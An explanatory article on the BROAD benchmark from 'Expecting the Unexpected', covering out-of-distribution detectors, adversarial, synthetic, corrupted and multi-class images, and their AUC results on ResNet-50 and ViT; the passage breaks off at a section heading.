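# Expecting the Unexpected: Ioannis Mitliagkas and co-authors on broad out-of-distribution detection

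## The problem of unfamiliar inputs and where the paper came from

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine learning model's training data. A model that analyses medical scans may receive a scan from a faulty machine, and a model that identifies animals may receive an image of one that was never in its training data. In both cases, the people relying on the model would want a warning.

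In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2024) tested whether existing methods can detect five kinds of unfamiliar image: images of classes the model hasn't learned, images altered by an attacker, computer-generated images, degraded images, and images with several objects. The methods did well on unlearned classes but were inconsistent on the rest. The researchers then combined several methods with a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model of which combinations of scores are usual, and got more consistent results.

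An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the training data. Here that source is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. An input is *out-of-distribution* if its source differs in some way, and this difference is called a *distribution shift*.

### Why a classifier always gives an answer

Take a classifier with three classes, zebra, banana and pizza, and give it a photograph of a giraffe. No label fits, but the classifier has no fourth option. It first turns the image into *features*, a list of numbers that represent the image inside the network. From these it computes one raw score per class, the *logit*, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

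$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

If the giraffe's logits are 4 for zebra, 1 for banana and 0 for pizza, their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. These three probabilities have to add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for "none of these". The 93.6% means only that the zebra logit was well ahead of the other two. Adding 10 to every logit would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

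*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) showed that when a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, its top probability averaged 91%. Real digits usually got even higher probabilities, so the top probability could separate digits from noise fairly well, even though it was useless as a literal measure of confidence.

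A *detector* is a rule that scores how unfamiliar each input looks and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Detectors compute the score from the softmax probabilities, the logits, the features, or a mixture of these. *Expecting The Unexpected* applies them to two classifiers, both trained on ImageNet-1K. One is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that builds up its features by passing small filters over the image. The other is a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other.

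### Robustness and detection

Robustness is the ability to answer correctly despite a shift, for example by labelling a zebra in a snowstorm as a zebra. Detection only flags the input so that a person or a backup system can take over. A flag is the best the system can do for the giraffe, which has no correct label, but a correct answer is more useful for the zebra.

Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) concede this in *CADet*, an earlier paper by four of the same authors. They justify detection by arguing that high accuracy under every shift that matters is very hard to reach, while a detector lets a system anticipate its own failure and react.

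Work on adversarial images gives an idea of how hard it is to handle unfamiliar inputs. An attacker changes an image's pixels slightly so that the classifier gives a wrong label, and a classifier that has learned to withstand one attack often fails against another. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (2022), by Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret, Ioannis Mitliagkas and colleagues, starts from this problem. It treats each attack as its own distribution shift and penalises the classifier during training when its losses differ from attack to attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy against an attacker free to choose among a collection of attacks rose from 16.9% with the best earlier defence to 23.5%, so the attacker still succeeded on about three images in four.

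"Expecting the Unexpected" gives a further reason to use a detector, specific to attacks. An attack built against one model often works on another, so an attacker can fool a system without access to it. With a detector in place, the attacker has to design the attack around the detector too. Mitliagkas and his co-authors admit that attacks designed that way typically go undetected.

Improving detection can also make a classifier less robust. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports an experiment with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be uncertain about images far from its training data. A small network trained this way got better at detecting novel classes but worse at labelling known classes whose appearance had changed. *Expecting The Unexpected* avoids this problem by focusing on *post-hoc* detectors, which engineers add to a trained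 classifier without retraining it.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the snowy zebra. The zebra is a *covariate shift*, a known class where only the appearance has changed, while the giraffe is a *semantic shift*, a class the model never learned. *COOkeD* (2025) reserves the term OOD for semantic shift and counts the zebra as in-distribution, because the classifier ought to be able to handle it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) also treats flagging such an image as a mistake. *OODBench* (2026) describes a field moving towards failure detection, which aims to flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already set that task in 2016, alongside the task of spotting inputs from a different distribution. The benchmark paper scores detectors on both. If the classifier labels a snowy zebra correctly, flagging it is a success in *distribution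 shift detection*. The image doesn't count in *error detection*, which compares shifted images that the classifier gets wrong with ordinary images that it gets right.

### Measuring a detector with AUC

The paper's measure is the area under the curve (AUC), expressed as a percentage. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's interpretation, this is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random in-distribution input.

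AUC is the percentage of pairs in which a detector scores a strange image higher than an ordinary one. Suppose a detector gives three ordinary images the scores 1, 2 and 4, and two strange images the scores 3 and 5. There are six pairs of one strange and one ordinary image. The 5 is higher than all three ordinary scores and the 3 is higher than two of them, so the AUC is five out of six, or 83. Random scores would give an AUC of 50, and a perfect detector would reach 100. Calculating AUC requires no threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors whose scores are on different scales.

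If the two strange images score 0 and 3 instead, the 0 loses every pair and the 3 again wins two, so the AUC is 2 out of 6, or 33%. This is worse than random guessing. The detector does pick up a difference between the groups, but it ranks the strange images as *more* normal than the ordinary ones, so a threshold would tend to accept them.

Reversing the scores would turn 33 into 67, but this fails when the same detector has to handle several kinds of unfamiliar input. On ResNet-50, one detector in the paper has an AUC of about 13 on one set of adversarial images and about 91 on a set of photographs from classes the model hasn't learned. Reversing its scores would raise the first AUC to about 87 but lower the second to about 9, and nobody knows in advance which kind of input will arrive.

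AUC doesn't account for how rare strange inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that it isn't ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. If one input in 1,000 is strange, and a detector catches 95% of the strange inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of the ordinary ones, it will raise 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones per 100,000 inputs. *Expecting The Unexpected* omits the precision-recall measure as redundant with AUC. That may be fair for ranking detectors, but somebody deciding whether to install one would need more than its AUC.

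### Detectors that expect a particular surprise

Guille-Escuret and colleagues object that researchers have tested detectors almost entirely on novel classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) supports this. It describes semantic shift as the focus of many of the detection tasks it covers, and mentions adversarial images and changes of style as examples of covariate shift. If a detector is both designed for and tested on novel classes alone, a good result doesn't show whether it can detect other kinds of unfamiliar input. Guille-Escuret and colleagues write that such methods reliably catch only the inputs they were "specifically designed to expect".

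Their example is CSI, a method from Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*. Tack and colleagues trained a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. They then scored a new image $x$ by comparing its features $z(x)$ with those of the training images $x_m$:

$$s(x) = \max_m \; \text{sim}(z(x_m), z(x)) \cdot \lVert z(x) \rVert$$

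The first factor is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image, which depends only on the direction of the two feature vectors. The second is the norm, or length, of the new image's vector. The norm helps because this kind of training tends to lengthen the vectors of in-distribution images, so a short vector suggests that the image shows something new. A high score means "familiar", the reverse of the convention used for AUC above.

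Some invented numbers show how this can go wrong. An ordinary image with similarity 0.9 and norm 20 scores 18. An image from a novel class, with similarity 0.7 and norm 12, scores 8.4, and its low norm helps the detector catch it easily. But Guille-Escuret and colleagues report in *CADet* that adversarial changes typically *increase* the norm. An attacked image with similarity 0.8 and norm 30 scores 24, so its high norm makes it look the most familiar of the three. *CADet* does not include CSI in its comparison of detectors on adversarial images, so this example is based on how the score works, not on a measured failure.

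*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that detectors meant for novel classes rely heavily on changes in appearance, so they tend to flag known classes that merely look different. This complicates the idea that detectors catch only what their designers expected. If anything, it strengthens the case for testing on many kinds of shift, because a detector's intended purpose is an imperfect guide to what it responds to.

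### The authors and the work that led here

Charles Guille-Escuret, Pierre-André Noël, Ioannis Mitliagkas, David Vazquez and João Monteiro wrote the paper. Noël, Vazquez and Monteiro worked at ServiceNow Research, the research arm of a software company. Mitliagkas was at the Université de Montréal and Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, and Guille-Escuret belonged to all three institutions. They posted the first version in August 2023. The final version appeared in the Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, where they presented it as a poster on 13 December.

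Mitliagkas, the third author, is an associate professor who also works part-time at Google DeepMind. On a personal web page, Mitliagkas lists Guille-Escuret as a PhD student and includes optimization, the dynamics of games, and generalization and domain adaptation among recent research topics. The page mentions that *CADet* was accepted but contains no separate view on OOD detection, and the claims in *Expecting the Unexpected* belong to all five authors.

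The idea of using one detector for several kinds of unexpected input predates this group's work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that they knew of no detector that worked well on both out-of-distribution and adversarial images, and proposed one. They described each class by a bell-shaped distribution over the network's features and scored an image by its distance from the nearest class. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-100 images, their detector caught 90.9% of the images in LSUN, a collection of scenes, compared with 45.6% for the previous best method. On one strong adversarial attack against CIFAR-10 images, the figure rose from 82.9% to 95.8%.

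Four years later, in *CADet*, Guille-Escuret and colleagues objected that datasets with such different classes make the tests easy, and that the results don't carry over to practice. They worked on the same two problems, novel classes and adversarial images, with ImageNet as the in-distribution dataset. Their detector makes 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of an image and computes two averages. The *in-similarity* is how similar the copies' features are to each other, and the *out-similarity* is how similar they are to the features of copies made from 300 ordinary images. The detector rescales the out-similarity so that both averages vary equally on ordinary images, then adds the two to get the score.

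The two averages were sensitive to different kinds of input. In-similarity averaged 0.972 on ordinary images and barely changed on two sets of novel classes (0.967 and 0.969), but fell to between 0.948 and 0.954 under three attacks. Out-similarity fell furthest on the novel classes, from 0.321 to 0.296 and 0.275, and stayed above 0.30 under every attack. A detector that used only one of these signals would therefore be weaker on either novel classes or attacks.

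CADet reached an average AUC of 96 on three adversarial attacks without being tuned on adversarial images. The best competing detector reached 93, but it was tuned on them. On novel classes, CADet averaged 83, slightly behind the best established detector at 85. The authors tested CADet only on ResNet-50 and called those results insufficient for real-world use.

Tuning matters because a detector tuned on known attacks may miss new ones. *Expecting The Unexpected* argues that it probably will, citing Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that defences often fail to transfer between attacks. That finding is about robustness, however, and the paper infers that the same holds for detection. Lee and colleagues provide evidence against this, since they tuned their detector on one simple attack and used it successfully against three more complex ones. But these were all adversarial attacks, and neither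 Lee and colleagues nor the *CADet* group had tested a detector on computer-generated images or on photographs with several objects in them.

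## How the benchmark was built: five kinds of unexpected image

Guille-Escuret and colleagues named their benchmark BROAD, short for Benchmarking Resilience Over Anomaly Diversity. It has twelve datasets: three of novel classes, two of adversarial images, two of synthetic images, four of corrupted images and one of images with several classes. Each adversarial dataset covers two versions of one attack, so the researchers tested each classifier on fourteen sets of images.

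Mitliagkas and co-authors average a detector's AUC within each kind, and then across the five kinds. The one multi-class dataset therefore counts as much towards the overall score as all four corruptions together.

### Novel classes

BROAD's images of unlearned classes come from three existing datasets. iNaturalist contains photographs of plant and animal species, and OpenImage-O is a selection from Open Images, a large general collection. ImageNet-O is difficult by design, because its creators kept only images that a ResNet-50 had confidently placed in one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

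*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a standard software package and benchmark for comparing detectors. It divides the novel-class datasets for ImageNet into an easier and a harder group, based on how well detectors did on them. iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are in the easier group. The harder group consists of SSB-hard and NINCO, and BROAD includes neither. With a ResNet-50, a detector that uses only the top softmax probability had an average AUC of 85 on the easier group and 76 on the harder one. Apart from ImageNet-O, BROAD's novel classes may therefore be somewhat easier to detect than they could have been.

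### Adversarial images

The researchers used two established attacks. The simpler one, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image $x$ in small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases it. The clip operation then brings any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit. In BROAD, $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 and PGD takes 40 steps. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a pixel that starts at 0.40 can end up anywhere between 0.35 and 0.45.

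The other attack, AutoAttack, is a set of four attacks. The researchers ran all four on each image and kept the result that led to the most confident wrong label.

The researchers ran PGD and AutoAttack once against ResNet-50 and once against ViT, then tested both classifiers on all the resulting images. An attack is *white-box* if it targeted the classifier being tested and *black-box* if it targeted a different one. They didn't know in advance which would be easier to detect. White-box attacks should disturb the classifier's features more strongly, but black-box attacks might push the features further from those of ordinary images.

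The paper reports ResNet-50's accuracy under its own PGD attack as 39.3% in the main text but 2.2% in the appendix, and doesn't explain the difference. The other seven accuracies under attack differ by at most 2.4 points between the two places. The 2.2% figure seems more plausible, because ViT's accuracy under its own PGD attack is below 0.5% in both. ViT still labels about half of the images correctly under its own AutoAttack, which is surprising because AutoAttack is a set of four attacks and PGD alone leaves almost no images correctly labeled.

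### Synthetic images

Synthetic images come from a computer program instead of a camera. The researchers used two models and generated 25 images per ImageNet class with each, for a total of 25,000 images per model.

The first model, BigGAN, learned to imitate ImageNet photographs by training against a second network that learned to tell real images from generated ones. Given a class, it generates an image of that class. The second model, Stable Diffusion 2, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text description. The researchers inserted the name of each class into a fixed template, and when a class had several names, they picked one at random for each image.

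ResNet-50 labels 88.6% of the BigGAN images correctly, compared with 74.2% of real ImageNet photographs. Flagging the BigGAN images therefore doesn't protect a system from mistakes. ResNet-50 labels only 47.4% of the Stable Diffusion images correctly. Some of these errors may come from ambiguous prompts. For example, "crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and ImageNet has a class for each.

### Corrupted images

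A corruption makes an image worse without changing what it shows. ImageNet-C, an existing dataset, applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. BROAD uses four of them:

- defocus blur, which imitates a badly focused lens
- Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel value
- snow
- brightness, which makes the whole image lighter

The researchers applied the corruptions only at maximum strength because they wanted images that are hard to classify correctly, which would make detection matter more. This worked better for some corruptions than for others, with ResNet-50's accuracy falling to 5.7% with noise but only to 55.6% with brightness.

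### Images with several classes

The fifth kind of image in BROAD contains objects from more than one class. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had studied such images as an OOD detection problem before. If a classifier has to choose between "dog" and "cat", neither answer is right for a photograph of a dog next to a cat. In the researchers' more worrying example, a system that looks for dangerous objects might label an image of a knife and a hat as "hat" and treat it as safe.

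They built a dataset of such images, CoComageNet, from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have marked the outline of each object. The procedure had four steps:

1. Find the classes that COCO and ImageNet share. An automatic search for exact name matches found 17: zebra, backpack, umbrella, skis, kite, cup, banana, orange, broccoli, pizza, laptop, mouse, remote, microwave, toaster, refrigerator and vase.
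2. Keep the COCO training images that contain at least two of these classes.
3. For each image, add up the area that each class covers, and rank the images by the share that the *second-largest* class covers.
4. Keep the top 2,000.

The ranking in step 3 favors images in which neither class is a minor detail. Suppose one image is 60% pizza and 5% cup, and another is 30% pizza and 25% banana. The first has a ranking value of 5 and the second has 25, so the second is much more likely to be included.

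The researchers called the 17 matches "safe", but at least one is wrong. They matched COCO's kite, which is the toy, with ImageNet class n01608432, which is the bird of prey. A photograph of a toy kite and an umbrella therefore contains only one of the matched ImageNet classes. This probably affects a small part of the dataset, since a kite in the sky rarely covers much of an image.

CoComageNet also differs from ImageNet in ways unrelated to the number of classes, such as camera angle, distance and lighting. A detector might respond to those differences instead. To account for this, the researchers compared CoComageNet only with ImageNet photographs from the same 17 classes, and they built a control set, CoComageNet-mono, from 2,000 other COCO images.

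Apart from "person", each control image has COCO labels from only one of the 17 classes. A person holding several bananas qualifies, but a banana next to a cat doesn't. For each class, the researchers took the 157 or 158 qualifying images in which that class covered the largest share of the picture, or all of the qualifying images if there were fewer.

Most detectors don't pick out the control images, as they should if they were responding to COCO's general style. With ViT, the top softmax probability has an AUC of 71.93 on CoComageNet and 53.16 on the control set, where an AUC of 50 is chance. With ResNet-50, the figures are 67.52 and 53.32. All but one of the 17 existing detectors have control AUCs between 46 and 59 on both classifiers. This is good evidence that the extra classes make the difference for most detectors, although the control images may also be less cluttered, because the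 researchers chose them for having one large subject.

It is weaker evidence for the paper's own combined detectors. On ResNet-50, the three versions have AUCs of about 61 on CoComageNet and between 57 and 59 on the control set, so most of their small advantage over guessing could come from something other than the number of classes.

### What counts as a success

In distribution shift detection, which applies to all five kinds, the detector should flag every shifted image. Error detection applies to fewer kinds and counts only the shifted images that the classifier gets wrong.

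Error detection is stricter for attacks, using only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and comparing them with their originals. The researchers note that research on attacks usually looks only at successful ones, but that an operator may also want to know about failed attempts. Distribution shift detection covers both successful and failed attacks.

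Error detection applies to attacks and corruptions. The researchers also ran it on ordinary ImageNet photographs to see whether detectors catch everyday mistakes. It can't apply to novel classes or multi-class images, because they have no correct label to compare with. The researchers left out synthetic images because they saw no clear reason to include them.

How much the two tests differ depends on how often the classifier is right. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier labels correctly, as measured by Guille-Escuret and colleagues.

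| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 74.2 | 85.3 |
| BigGAN | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Stable Diffusion | 47.4 | 55.8 |
| Brightness | 55.6 | 76.1 |
| Snow | 15.6 | 56.8 |
| Defocus blur | 15.0 | 42.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 5.7 | 42.9 |

ResNet-50 classifies about 56 out of 100 brightened images correctly. In distribution shift detection, the detector should flag all 100, but the error detection test leaves out the 56 that ResNet-50 got right. With noise, ResNet-50 gets about 94 out of 100 images wrong, so the two tests use nearly the same shifted images.

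Neither test penalises a detector for flagging a shifted image that the classifier gets right. A detector that measured only brightness and ranked every brightened image above every ordinary one would have an AUC of 100 on both tests, even if it couldn't tell which brightened images the classifier had got wrong. The researchers found that detectors rank similarly on the two tests, and suggest that there may be no need to sacrifice one goal for the other. But the tests would tend to agree anyway, because both reward a detector for detecting the shift itself. Testing whether detectors can pick out the errors would require comparing brightened images the classifier got wrong with brightened images it got right.

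### Should a detector flag all five kinds?

Many detections that BROAD counts as correct, such as flagging a blurred dog, would be mistakes in the "full-spectrum" setting of Zhang and colleagues' OpenOOD. That setting follows *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* in requiring detectors to flag only novel classes. Its in-distribution images include ImageNet-C, which BROAD uses for its corruptions; ImageNet-R, which has known classes in other styles; and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

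They argue that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurred dog unknown. They also argue that a system usually withholds a flagged answer or marks it as unreliable, so flagging the blurred dog throws away a label that may well be correct. Most existing detectors do badly by this standard. On the harder novel classes, most lose more than 10 points of AUC when the changed images are counted as in-distribution.

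Part of the disagreement is about how severe the changes are. Zhang and colleagues sampled evenly from all 15 corruptions and all five strengths, while BROAD uses only the highest strength. Even with milder corruptions included, a standard ResNet-50 labels only 54% of their enlarged in-distribution set correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary photographs, so a detector that accepted everything in that set would let through many wrong answers.

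Their formal definition of OOD also doesn't quite fit their setting. Roughly, a source is OOD if almost all its images are of kinds that the training source practically never produces. ImageNet has practically no photographs covered in heavy noise, so taken literally, the definition would make BROAD's noisy images OOD after all.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* also argues that a correct answer is better than a flag in many cases, such as noisy images or scans from a different hospital. Engineers try to build classifiers whose predictions stay the same when only the appearance of an image changes. The paper argues that using those predictions to detect such changes conflicts with this aim, because the changes become harder to detect as the classifier gets better at handling them.

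The same paper casts doubt on treating multi-class images as a distribution shift at all, because ImageNet is full of them. The researchers used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs to which several labels apply, and ran five models on them, from a small ResNet to a very large vision transformer. The models were clearly more uncertain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images. Detectors based on logits could barely separate them from images of novel classes, with an AUC of about 60. Yet these photographs are in-distribution by definition, since they come from the same source as the training data.

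This is a problem for CoComageNet. Its images are more extreme, because the researchers chose them for having a large second object, but the classifier's training images also include pictures with two classes. The argument for flagging CoComageNet's images is that no single label is right, which is just as true of an ImageNet photograph with two classes. Yet BROAD counts a flag on the ImageNet photograph as a false alarm. Multi-class images may be better described as ambiguous than as out-of-distribution, though a person may still need to look at them.

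Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, defend flagging some images of known classes. They argue that a change in appearance can hide or remove the visual evidence the classifier needs. The task is then *ill-posed*, meaning the image doesn't contain enough information to justify any answer. A correct label would then be luck, and a doctor shouldn't rely on it.

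Their main example is a classifier that judges whether skin lesions are malignant, trained only on images without ink marks. Its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on images with purple ink and by about 9 on images with black ink. These are serious drops for a medical system, but they don't show that the task had become impossible. The inked images show different lesions from the clean ones, so the ink may not have caused the whole drop. Anthony and colleagues describe a continuum from harmless corruptions to changes that make the task meaningless, and accept that there is no agreed cutoff.

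Guille-Escuret and colleagues point out that making a classifier more robust may reduce its accuracy on ordinary images, though researchers disagree about this. A post-hoc detector leaves the classifier's answers unchanged. They also argue that some flags are useful whether or not the classifier is right. For example, an operator may want to know that an image is synthetic even if the classifier labels it correctly.

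That argument works well for synthetic images and attacks, where the origin of the image can matter in itself, but less well for corruptions, where the main reason to flag an image is that the model's answer may be wrong. With heavy noise, ResNet-50 is nearly always wrong, so a flag is clearly useful. With brightness, ViT is right about 76% of the time, not far below its 85% on ordinary photographs, so a detector that flagged every brightened image would mostly flag images ViT had classified correctly. In distribution shift detection, BROAD gives a detector full credit for flagging the image in both cases.

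## How existing detectors work and where they fail

Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran 17 existing scores on BROAD. Six measure how confident the classifier is, six compare an image's features with other features, and five alter the features, use gradients or combine several signals.

The researchers trained none of these scores on OOD images, because in practice nobody knows in advance what kind will turn up. ODIN is a partial exception, since the researchers used the default values for its two settings, and those defaults came from tuning on novel classes.

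### Scores based on confidence

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is just the classifier's top probability. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image. The maximum logit applies the same idea before softmax, and *energy* uses every logit:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$$

Higher energy suggests a less familiar image. Energy keeps some information that softmax discards. The giraffe with logits of 4, 1 and 0 had a top probability of 93.6%, and its energy is about -4.1. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probability at 93.6% but lowers the energy to about -14.1, which suggests a much more familiar image. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a real example, in which an ordinary image and a strange one had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of -11.19 and -7.11.

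*TriScore* (2026) points out that energy also has a weakness, because some classes get larger logits than others even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. The energy therefore depends partly on which class the classifier predicts.

The other three scores in this group are the length of the logit vector, DOCTOR's $D_\alpha$, and ODIN. $D_\alpha$ depends on the sum of the squared probabilities. ODIN changes the pixels slightly, divides the logits by a large constant (1,000 here), and then uses the top probability as its score.

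### Scores based on features

The Mahalanobis detector, from Lee and colleagues' 2018 work, measures how far an image's features $h(x)$ are from the average features $\mu_c$ of the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \min_c \; (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much features normally vary around their class average. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little across training images. Suppose one feature typically differs from its average by 1 and another, unrelated feature by 3. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score if it occurs in the first feature but only 1 if it occurs in the second.

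Lee and colleagues computed this distance at several layers and used OOD samples to learn each layer's weight. To avoid using OOD samples, Guille-Escuret and colleagues split the method into three scores: the distance at the first block of layers, the distance at the last layer, and an equally weighted average over all layers. Early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, so the all-layer score can pick up noise or blur that barely affects the last layer.

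SHE and Relation also compare an image's features with those of training images. The last score in this group is CADet's in-similarity. To save computation, "Expecting the Unexpected" uses only five altered copies per image and leaves out CADet's other half, the out-similarity.

### Altered features, gradients and hybrids

ReAct caps every feature at a fixed limit and then computes the energy as usual. With a limit of 2, the features 0.5, 1.8 and 9 become 0.5, 1.8 and 2. This helps because unfamiliar images often produce a few very large features, which can make the classifier look confident. DICE removes the less important connections between features and logits, and ASH sets small features to zero. On ViT, ASH's AUCs are within 0.01 of energy's on every set of images, so its pruning seems to have had almost no effect there.

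GradNorm measures how strongly the last layer's weights would change in a training step that pushed the classifier towards giving all $C$ classes the same probability. For that layer, the size of the gradient is proportional to a simple product:

$$G(x) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_c \big|p_c - \tfrac{1}{C}\big|\Big)$$

The first factor is the total size of the features, and the second is how far the probabilities are from uniform. A high value suggests a familiar image.

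Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined features and logits because some unfamiliar images are easy to detect from one and hard to detect from the other. ViM finds the directions in which training features mostly vary and measures the length of the leftover part $r$ of a new image's features, the part that lies outside those directions. It then treats this length as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class:

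$$s(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \lVert r \rVert}}{\sum_c e^{z_c} + e^{\alpha \lVert r \rVert}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones. With the giraffe's logits, an extra logit of 2 would get 11% of the probability and an extra logit of 5 would get 72%.

### Results on the five kinds of image

The table gives AUCs on ViT for five of the scores in distribution shift detection.

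| Detector | Novel classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corrupted | Multi-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.56 | 58.45 | 64.78 | 78.62 | 71.93 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.38 | 74.75 | 68.98 | 83.29 | 63.41 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.17 | 85.64 | 72.45 | 95.55 | 26.06 |
| DICE | 55.70 | 78.29 | 77.84 | 86.67 | 61.23 |
| ViM | 95.76 | 56.85 | 61.01 | 79.79 | 68.45 |

None of the 17 detectors does well on every type of out-of-distribution input. All-layer Mahalanobis is the best at detecting attacks and corruptions but the worst on multi-class images. DICE is the best on synthetic images but close to chance on novel classes. ViM combines two signals, yet it is weaker on attacks than either version of Mahalanobis in the table.

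MSP does relatively well on multi-class images, probably because the classifier splits its probability between two recognisable objects. Feature distance gives a weaker signal, since both objects are familiar. Guille-Escuret and colleagues note that detectors that do well on attacks tend to do badly on multi-class images, and vice versa.

### Scores worse than guessing

All-layer Mahalanobis has an AUC of 26 on multi-class images with ViT and 30 with ResNet-50, so it usually ranks them as more normal than ordinary photographs. On the control images with one main class, its AUC is about 47 with either classifier, so the extra objects seem to matter more than COCO's general style. *Expecting the Unexpected* doesn't explain the reversal. A mixture of objects may produce features that are closer to the averages than those of one distinctive object.

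The reversal under attack is easier to explain. When PGD targets ResNet-50, ODIN has an AUC of 12.9 on the resulting images, while last-layer Mahalanobis has 88.2. PGD keeps lowering the probability of the correct label even after the label has flipped, and one way to do this is to keep raising a wrong class's logit. The classifier can end up more confident than it is on ordinary photographs, and ODIN treats high confidence as a sign that an image is familiar. But the features that produce this confidence are unusual, and Mahalanobis detects them. The same happens when PGD targets ViT, where ODIN has an AUC of 11.9 and last-layer Mahalanobis has 78.5.

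Other attacks don't have this effect. On ResNet-50, ODIN scores 79.7 against AutoAttack. When ResNet-50 receives PGD images made to fool ViT (black-box PGD), ODIN scores 55.0 and last-layer Mahalanobis drops to 46.8. So white-box PGD is much easier than black-box PGD for Mahalanobis and much harder for ODIN. ODIN averages 54.4 over all four sets of attacked images, which is close to chance, even though it fails almost completely on white-box PGD.

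Kozyra and Reinert (2026) partly confirmed the pattern in *TASTE*, where they tested detectors on a ResNet-50 with three attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack. The average AUC was 25 for MSP and 22 for energy, but 68 for Mahalanobis. ODIN had 65, so its collapse in BROAD may depend on the details of the attack or the settings.

An attacker could also target feature distance directly. Lee and colleagues tried this against their own detector by generating meaningless images that minimized Mahalanobis distance. They concluded that the detector was robust to these images and that slightly changing the input before scoring was especially helpful.

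### Two image generators, two different results

Guille-Escuret and colleagues write that many methods do significantly better than guessing on synthetic images, whichever generator made them, but their ResNet-50 results don't support this well. On Stable Diffusion images, 16 of the 17 scores have AUCs above 50, and all-layer Mahalanobis reaches 81. On BigGAN images, 12 of the 17 are below 50, including MSP at 41 and ViM at 32.

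This is probably because BigGAN was trained on ImageNet. Its images resemble typical members of each class, and ResNet-50 classifies them more accurately than it does real photographs. A detector that looks for low classifier confidence or unusual features will therefore find fewer signs of either.

GradNorm does much better on BigGAN images, with an AUC of 76. ResNet-50 tends to be more confident on these images, which should increase the second factor in GradNorm's formula, so the product can only be lower if the total size of the features is smaller. BigGAN images may therefore produce weak features that still clearly favor one class. On Stable Diffusion images, GradNorm's AUC is only 55.

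With ViT, most detectors score slightly above 50 on BigGAN images, and only DICE (86), GradNorm (74) and CADet (69) score above 60. The researchers' remark is true of a few detectors, but the averages for "synthetic images" don't show how much the results depend on the generator.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, got similar results when they ran 21 detectors on BROAD's adversarial, synthetic and multi-class images, and on three sets of images showing known classes with a changed appearance. They used ResNet-50 and, unlike the BROAD researchers, tuned the detectors on images of novel classes. On BigGAN images, 15 of the 21 detectors had AUCs below 50. GradNorm again had the highest AUC on these images (76) and was again weak on Stable Diffusion images (55). A detector called Gram had the highest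 AUC on Stable Diffusion images (79) but only 32 on BigGAN images.

The rerun differs on PGD, where MSP had an AUC of 63 and ODIN 49. Mondal and colleagues give one figure for PGD, while BROAD has separate white-box and black-box versions, so the results aren't directly comparable.

Their own detector, PLF, reshapes each feature with a function made of three straight segments and then computes the energy. It was the only detector in the top three on every benchmark they ran, including four with novel classes. Still, its AUC averaged only 71 over the eight sets of shifted images and was 54 on BigGAN images.

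Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant before taking the top probability, had the highest average, 72. This is strange because it is nearly the same method as MSP. The two differ by less than 2 points on novel classes for the same classifier, but by 20 points on BigGAN images. Someone should check the 20-point difference before relying on the ranking.

### How much depends on the classifier

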